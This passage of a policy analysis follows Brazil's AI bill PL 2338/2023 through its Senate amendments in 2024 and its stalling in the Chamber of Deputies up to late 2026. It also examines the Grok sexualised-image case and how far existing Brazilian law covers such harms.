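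On this point the Senate text favoured the platforms more than the jurists' bill had. Gomes also deleted risks to information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process and political pluralism from the criteria for adding new high-risk uses, so a regulator would lack the most obvious grounds for adding recommendation algorithms later. He removed an article that linked generative AI to information integrity, and inserted article 77 to prevent interpretations that would restrict freedom of expression.

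The draft defined information integrity in terms of reliability, accuracy and consistency. Marcos Rogério asked who would have the power to decide what was reliable, and argued that it would be a government "ministry of truth". Gomes accepted that the entry on internet applications was too generic and could have unwanted effects on free expression.

Humberto Costa, a Workers' Party senator, had defended the principle earlier in the same meeting, arguing that the bill dealt with those who produce AI systems, not those who spread false news. He said that someone who pays for an AI-written article should be able to expect it to be accurate. Bia Barbosa of Reporters Without Borders similarly told Núcleo that the principle was about making systems more reliable and did not require platforms to moderate individual posts. Her organisation said that pressure from technology companies and far-right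 parties had removed moderation and recommendation systems from the law's scope, leaving them to possible future legislation.

The objection to vague wording is reasonable, since a regulator enforcing "accuracy" could end up judging content, but it is a much weaker reason to remove the algorithms from the high-risk list. High-risk status mainly brings duties to document, test and explain a system, and a platform can test whether its algorithm discriminates without anyone ruling on whether a post is true. The senators could have deleted the disputed criteria and kept the classification. They also rejected a narrower proposal by Rogério Carvalho, another Workers' Party senator, to class large-scale content distribution as high risk on services open to minors or affecting their rights.

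Some mentions of information integrity remained because the government insisted on keeping the concept in at least part of the bill. Rafael Zanatta, a director of Data Privacy Brasil, told Núcleo that specialists had no common understanding of what the term meant. His comment supports Marcos Rogério's complaint about the wording, even though Zanatta's organisation broadly supported the bill.

### General-purpose and generative AI

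The Senate text partly fills the gap that critics had identified after ChatGPT's release. Article 30 imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI, and Gomes extended it to generative AI at Vieira's request. Developers whose systems pose a systemic risk must prepare technical documentation and clear instructions for the companies that build on, distribute or use them. A firm that turns a language model into a hiring tool, for example, would have more of the information it needs to meet its own duties.

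Some senators wanted to limit these duties further. Gomes refused, saying the text already confined them to systems with systemic risk. He also refused to let companies change a system's purpose without a change in their legal role, because a new purpose alone can alter the level of risk. This matters especially for general-purpose models, since a company can turn a harmless writing assistant into a tool for assessing benefit claims without changing the underlying model.

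Senator Nelsinho Trad had also asked for rules on interactive AI. Gomes thought the subject needed more study and instead added article 78, which requires periodic opinions on whether the law needs updating.

### Protections for workers

Earlier drafts contained collective protections for workers, including provisions on mass layoffs and a role for workers in impact reports. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) reports that Gomes cut them on 28 November at the CNI's request. This left guidelines for public policy, to which Gomes added training programmes proposed by Senator Fabiano Contarato. He rejected further amendments on the subject, arguing that the text offered minimum guarantees and that the executive was the right place to develop the debate.

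That argument is somewhat convincing for a subject as broad as AI's effect on jobs, which a law on AI systems is unlikely to settle. It is less convincing for the role in impact reports, a specific procedure that would have fitted easily into the bill. Workers often know how a management system behaves in practice, which the company assessing it may not know.

Costa raised the separate problem of app workers who lose their accounts without knowing why. He wanted a guarantee of human review for algorithmic decisions at work and said that the text did not fully provide it. The high-risk rules partly meet this demand, since they cover hiring and promotion. But a review helps one worker at a time, after the decision, and would do little about a company that replaced a whole department with AI.

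### Payment for copyrighted works

The copyright rules, by contrast, became stricter. Machado Meyer's *Federal Senate approves artificial intelligence regulatory framework* lists the main ones. Large technology companies must publish which protected works they used to train their systems, and authors can refuse the use of their works. An experimental scheme would let the two sides negotiate payment, taking into account the company's economic power and the effect of the use. Martins considers the duty to pay perhaps the bill's most distinctive feature, and notes that academic and other public institutions can use protected material to train systems for research.

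Artists campaigned for these rules. The singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat spoke at the hearing of 3 July, and in December Senator Randolfe Rodrigues presented a letter of support signed by Caetano Veloso, Chico Buarque and Fernanda Torres, among others. Costa compared creative work to the iron a metalworks has to buy, and saw no reason why AI companies should get their raw material free.

ABES, the software association that had campaigned for PL 21/2020, and other business groups warned that the requirements could make AI development in Brazil unfeasible. The risk is probably greatest for Brazilian developers, who have less money than their foreign competitors and a greater need for material in Portuguese. Adjusting payment to a company's economic power would help them, but they would still have to find and negotiate with the owners of a very large number of works.

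Marcos Rogério agreed that authors deserved protection but wanted to put the rules in the copyright law. Otherwise, he argued, Brazil would have two special laws on the same question, and courts would have to decide which prevailed. He offered to work on a separate, urgent bill. His concern is legitimate, but authors had good reason to prefer a bill that was about to pass over one not yet written. Gomes kept the rules in the AI bill and accepted one copyright amendment in full and seven in part, to balance the interests of the sectors involved.

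### Liability and supervision

The Senate text provides for more than one liability regime, according to Dannemann Siemsen's *Approval of the Artificial Intelligence bill by the Brazilian Senate* (2024). This is in line with what Belli and colleagues had asked for. Gomes also added "to the extent of their participation" to article 32, which requires companies to cooperate, so that each company's duty would match its role.

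The text creates a national system for AI regulation and governance, the SIA, which joins a coordinating authority with the existing sector regulators. In June 2024 the draft still left the choice of the main regulator to the executive, according to Covington's *Key Vote Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024). By November, Gomes had chosen the ANPD because he thought a new central agency could add bureaucracy without protecting rights any better.

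In December, Gomes made the limits of the ANPD's role explicit after amendments by Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus. Sector regulators supervise their own sectors, and the ANPD acts directly only where a sector has no regulator. The financial regulator would therefore supervise a bank's credit scoring, while the ANPD would probably supervise a retailer's hiring system. Gomes rejected a proposal to give employers' confederations seats in the SIA because the SIA coordinates public bodies and does not represent economic sectors.

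Belli and colleagues had asked Brazil to name those who would apply its AI rules and to give them a budget. The Senate met the first request, and Gomes acknowledged that the ANPD would need investment and perhaps a new structure for its added responsibilities. The residual role reduces the ANPD's workload, but it still has to coordinate regulators that are older and in some cases much larger.

### The vote

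A deal between government and opposition allowed the committee to approve the text on 5 December 2024 by symbolic vote, which does not record how each senator voted. Brasil de Fato reported that Gomes had to remove some passages to get the deal. Just before the vote, the committee's chair, Carlos Viana, said that only people who manipulate false news fail to defend information integrity, although the text had just lost most of its provisions on the subject.

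Gomes thanked both the CNI and the Coalizão Direitos na Rede for their support. Martins calls the result "watered-down", and on platforms and workers it was weaker than Gomes's earlier drafts. Data Privacy Brasil thought it still protected fundamental rights. The think tank ITS Rio counted 56 obligations in the November version, more than half of which applied equally to developers, distributors and the companies using a system. Most of the obligations in the EU's AI Act fall on developers alone. The ITS Rio count does not measure how much each obligation would cost.

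The full Senate took up the bill on 10 December. Government senators had said they would reopen the amendments on information integrity at this stage. The Workers' Party, the Liberal Party and the Progressistas each requested a separate vote on an amendment, but all three withdrew their requests. Gomes rejected the 31 floor amendments still pending, and the Senate approved the text by another symbolic vote. Four senators registered their opposition: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta.

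With the vote, the Senate also shelved PL 21/2020 and the other joined bills. On 17 March 2025, it sent PL 2338/2023 to the Chamber of Deputies, which had passed PL 21/2020 less than four years earlier.

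## The bill in the Chamber of Deputies, 2025 to December 2026

The Chamber of Deputies has had PL 2338/2023 since March 2025, and there is no sign that it has voted on the bill. On 1 October 2026 the bill was still under discussion there, with 37 other bills attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Leitão's column of 23 November, *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs* (2026), describes it as stalled. The Senate text of December 2024 is therefore still the only version either house has approved, and it is not law.

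Curzi is not known to have commented on PL 2338/2023 in this period. Her work from 2025 and 2026 deals with sexualised AI images, online advertising and election rules, and some of it concerns technologies that the Chamber is debating.

### The special committee and the postponement

Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, created a special committee for the bill in April 2025. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025) gives it 33 full members, plus one seat that rotates among parties not otherwise represented. Luísa Canziani, who wrote the Chamber's final version of PL 21/2020, chairs the committee, and Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the Progressistas is the rapporteur.

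The Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) scheduled public hearings for June to September 2025, followed by a report and a committee vote. Carneiro and Fernandes report in *Informação Técnica* that the committee was still gathering opinions on 24 November, when it held a seminar in Fortaleza. The government publicly supported the Senate's work. Pita, a director in the president's communications secretariat, praised the text as more flexible than before and suited to Brazilian conditions in the presentation *Proteção de direitos fundamentais e novas tecnologias de Inteligência Artificial*.

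Ribeiro had not finished the report by June 2026. At a forum in Lisbon that month, he argued for a "living law" on AI, according to PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026). Sobreira (2026) reported in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* that Ribeiro also asked Congress to prioritise incentives for data centres but ruled out putting them in the AI bill.

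On 9 June, Motta ruled out a vote that week because the report was unfinished, other business was blocking the Chamber's agenda, and the two houses still had to talk (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The talks matter because any change the Chamber makes sends the bill back to the Senate. By mid-July, Congress had put the vote off until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026).

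After the elections, another technology bill was ahead of PL 2338/2023. This was PL 4675/2025, a government proposal to set up a unit in the competition authority, Cade, to supervise the largest technology companies. On 24 November the Chamber postponed the vote on that bill too, and the bill's rapporteur expected it the following week, according to Altoé (2026), in *Câmara adia novamente votação do projeto de lei de mercados digitais*.

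### Pressure from companies and from Washington

Leitão blames the delay on deputies aligned with the technology platforms, a group the government has begun to call the "big tech" caucus. He says the companies want to postpone the AI bill for as long as possible and, if that fails, to strip it of substance and leave risk classification and copyright to later regulation.

The column's evidence is mostly about the competition bill. Industry associations gave deputies letters and briefing material against it, and Nikolas Ferreira, a Liberal Party deputy, celebrated on video when it came off the agenda. Leitão describes no comparable episode for PL 2338/2023. The same deputies may well be slowing both bills, but the reasons Motta gave in June would explain much of the delay on their own.

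The evidence of American pressure on the AI bill is also indirect. Martins's 2025 article linked the bill's uncertain future to the technology companies' closer relations with Donald Trump. By November 2026, twenty Republican members of the US Congress had asked the White House to make "the Brazilian bill" a priority in all trade talks with Brazil, but the context suggests they meant the competition bill. Trump threatened a 100% tariff on countries that tax American digital services, and PL 2338/2023 imposes no such tax. The request and the threat could still make deputies more cautious about any law that affects American technology companies.

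Some in industry would prefer a law to none. In a study of the bill's effect on companies, FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, wrote that the lack of a specific framework for AI created legal uncertainty. It asked for clear rules that would promote innovation without giving up safety or fundamental rights.

### The provisions in dispute

The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), a body that represents several sectors, has made the most detailed proposals for changing the Senate text. Its technical note of March 2026 supports the bill and suggests new wording for some articles.

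| Provision | Senate text | CGI.br's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Art. 12, preliminary risk assessment | Companies "may" carry one out, and can benefit if they do | Companies "must" carry one out, and regulators decide when a simpler version is enough |
| Art. 13, prohibited uses | Covers systems meant to produce sexual abuse material involving children | Adds nude or sexual material made without the express consent of the people shown |
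| Arts. 15 and 16, high-risk list | Regulators can add uses | Keep this power, with public participation, technical reasons and time for companies to adapt |
| Art. 77, freedom of expression | Leaves systems such as content moderation to separate legislation | Delete |

The change to article 12 replaces one word, *poderá* ("may"), with *deverá* ("must"), but most of the high-risk duties depend on it. CGI.br points out that risk-based regulation gives companies part of the state's work of identifying and managing risks. It is contradictory to give them that work and then make the first step optional.

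The check would be much simpler than an algorithmic impact assessment. A company would compare its system with the criteria in the law, perhaps using a regulator's template. The retailer in the earlier example would only need to see that hiring is on the high-risk list. CGI.br compares the check with the EU's AI Act, which requires a provider to document its reasons if it believes a system on the Act's high-risk list is not high risk, before putting that system on the market. The check's simplicity is a good answer to the worry about burdens that led Gomes to make the assessment voluntary, particularly since small companies could get a shorter version.

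According to Leitão, the companies' fallback is for Congress to leave risk classification to later regulation. The high-risk duties would then apply to no systems until a regulator acted, which could take a long time given the ANPD's slow progress on rules for automated decisions.

Article 77 concerns the social media systems that the Senate took off the high-risk list. CGI.br wants regulators to be able to consider content moderation systems, in coordination with Brazil's internet law and any future law on platforms. Deleting the article would not make these systems high risk or restore the information integrity criteria that Gomes removed. Without those criteria, a regulator would still have weaker grounds for adding the systems to the list than under his earlier draft.

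In a co-written article on a closely related problem, Curzi examines how the idea of information integrity could change platforms' responsibility for the advertising they carry. According to a summary by the Digital Technology for Democracy Lab, the article's argument is that business models based on algorithmic ranking can damage the integrity of public debate, so platforms should have to be transparent, open to outside observation and accountable. Because this argument concerns the business model rather than individual posts, it is less vulnerable to the "ministry of truth" objection that senators raised in 2024. Transparency rules could go in an AI law or in a law on platforms.

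CGI.br supports the Senate's decision to make the ANPD the coordinator of the SIA. It also commented on the institutional arrangements in PL 6237/2025, a separate AI governance bill before Congress, and offered to join the Committee for Regulation and Innovation in Artificial Intelligence (CRIA). If both bills advance, Congress will have to specify which decisions belong to CRIA and which to the ANPD. Otherwise companies could face the confusion over responsibility that Belli and colleagues criticised in the EBIA.

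CGI.br also asked the Chamber to allow enough time between Ribeiro's new text and the final vote. The request is reasonable given how late Canziani's final version of PL 21/2020 appeared.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok is an AI chatbot made by xAI and built into the social network X. Around the end of 2025, people used it to turn photographs of others, including photographs other users had posted, into sexualised images. *Grok Unleashed*, a study that the consumer organisation Idec presented in Portuguese, collected 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 53% showed people wearing little clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 400 images (2%) showed people who looked 18 or younger. These figures do not show how many of the people had consented.

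On 14 January 2026, the ANPD received a complaint from federal deputy Erika Hilton that Grok violated the LGPD. Six days later, the ANPD, the National Consumer Secretariat and federal prosecutors published a joint recommendation to X. Nascimento (2026) reports in *Brazil recommends X block sexualized content using Grok* that the recommendation gave the company 30 days to create mechanisms for removing sexualized content. The text on gov.br relies on the ANPD's existing powers under article 55-J of the LGPD. According to Data Privacy Brasil's (2026) summary, the ANPD's technical note on the case identified misleadingly plausible images, the processing of children's data without safeguards and a lack of transparency.

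Curzi wrote an article on the case, *Companies profit from the digital sexualization of women and children*, and discussed it in an interview with Fast Company Brasil. The DTD Lab describes the article as being about a tool that allowed thousands of such images to be made without any control. Curzi told the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo that there were almost no barriers left to making fake nudes, because so many tools were available. She thought the ANPD could more actively supervise the companies that provide them.

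This argument puts the responsibility on the toolmaker, who can prevent many images at once, while a victim can only react to the images she finds. The Grok case supports Curzi's point that the ANPD has room to act, though the authority investigated after a deputy complained, when the images were already circulating.

Her longest treatment of the subject is a policy brief by Curzi, Nunes, Dos Santos and Gaspar (2026), *Desindexação de Sites de “Nudify” pelo Google*. It asks Google to remove "nudify" sites, which produce fake nudes from ordinary photographs, from its search results. Google already removes intimate images posted without consent when victims ask, and delists sites that mainly host sexual exploitation. Curzi and her co-authors want it to treat nudify sites the same way, since the sites' function is to produce such images. They consider this a proportionate way to reduce risk,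 not censorship of lawful content.

The brief uses five years of Google Trends data, in which Brazilian searches for "nudify" first register in July 2023 and peak in the week of 28 December 2025, when the Grok images were spreading. The summary puts the peak in May 2025, possibly because one chart averages three weeks at a time. Google Trends measures relative interest, so the data cannot show how many people searched. The brief claims that Portuguese terms dominate the related searches, although by its own count 22 of the 35 terms are in English. The case for delisting does not depend on these numbers, because a site built to undress people without their consent is harmful at any level of traffic. But delisting would not affect access to Grok, which people reach through X.

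### What existing law covers and what the bill would add

The brief reviews seven Brazilian laws and does not include PL 2338/2023 among them. Together they reach most of the people and companies involved:

- The person who makes or shares a fake nude can owe compensation under the Civil Code. A law of 2025 also increases the penalty for psychological violence against women when the offender uses AI to alter a victim's image or voice.
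- Platforms have duties to remove intimate images under the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's internet law of 2014, which the Supreme Court has since interpreted more strictly. Consumer law may also apply where a platform earns money from the tools.
- Toolmakers often process photographs without a valid legal basis, which can lead to penalties from the ANPD under the LGPD.
- Providers of services that children are likely to use must prevent and reduce the risk of sexual exploitation under the Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent. It took effect in March 2026, too late for the first weeks of the Grok case.

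The Senate text would ban developing, deploying or using an AI system to enable child sexual abuse material. That would let regulators act against a tool before anyone had used it on a real child. However, the text has no equivalent ban for material involving adults. A Security Hero study found that 99% of the people in sexually explicit deepfakes were women, according to Global Voices' *A warning on how AI and deepfakes can become an ’excessive risk‘* (2026).

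CGI.br's addition to article 13 would close that gap, but both bans depend on the system's purpose. A nudify site's purpose is obvious, but xAI could say that Grok's purpose is to answer questions and edit pictures, and that users abused it. The ban would also have to apply to companies that release a general tool without reasonable safeguards against foreseeable abuse to cover such a case clearly. The Senate text's duty to label synthetic content would not help much, because a fake nude can humiliate someone even if everybody knows it is fake.

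A compulsory preliminary assessment could be more useful against a tool like Grok, since it would make the company look for these risks before release. In June 2026 a government working group, the Grupo de Trabalho sobre deepfakes, recommended changes to the bill covering this assessment for generative AI, fake nudes, excessive risk and the rights of people affected.

### The case that existing law is enough

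The business associations that defended PL 21/2020 argued in 2021 that Brazil's courts, regulators and existing laws already protected individual rights. The Grok case is good evidence for that argument. Three authorities responded within a week of Hilton's complaint without needing an AI law, and Congress passed targeted laws on deepfakes and children while the general bill was still pending. CGI.br itself notes that systems which are neither high-risk, generative nor general-purpose would have few duties under the bill, and that other laws already impose some of these.

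Congress can also keep legislating on AI one subject at a time. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a separate bill for consumers of AI, which includes a right to human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). This bill might protect some people sooner than PL 2338/2023 would, but it may not cover job applicants, who are not obviously consumers.

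Elections test the sector approach because the Superior Electoral Court has its own rules on AI. In 2026 the court refused to fine the candidate Flávio Bolsonaro over a deepfake used at his party convention. According to the DTD Lab, Curzi called the ruling the court's first signal of how it would apply the rules, but warned that its subjective criteria could cause uncertainty and more litigation. In earlier remarks summarised by the DTD Lab, she defended the court's power to regulate electoral disinformation and also called for a specific law with transparency duties and sanctions.

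Existing law works best when the harm is visible. The Grok images, for example, were public, and a member of Congress complained about them. But a person wrongly rejected by a hiring or credit system may never learn that an algorithm was involved, and so never use her rights under article 20 of the LGPD. The bill's high-risk duties would matter most in those cases, because a company would have to test its system for discrimination even if no one complained.
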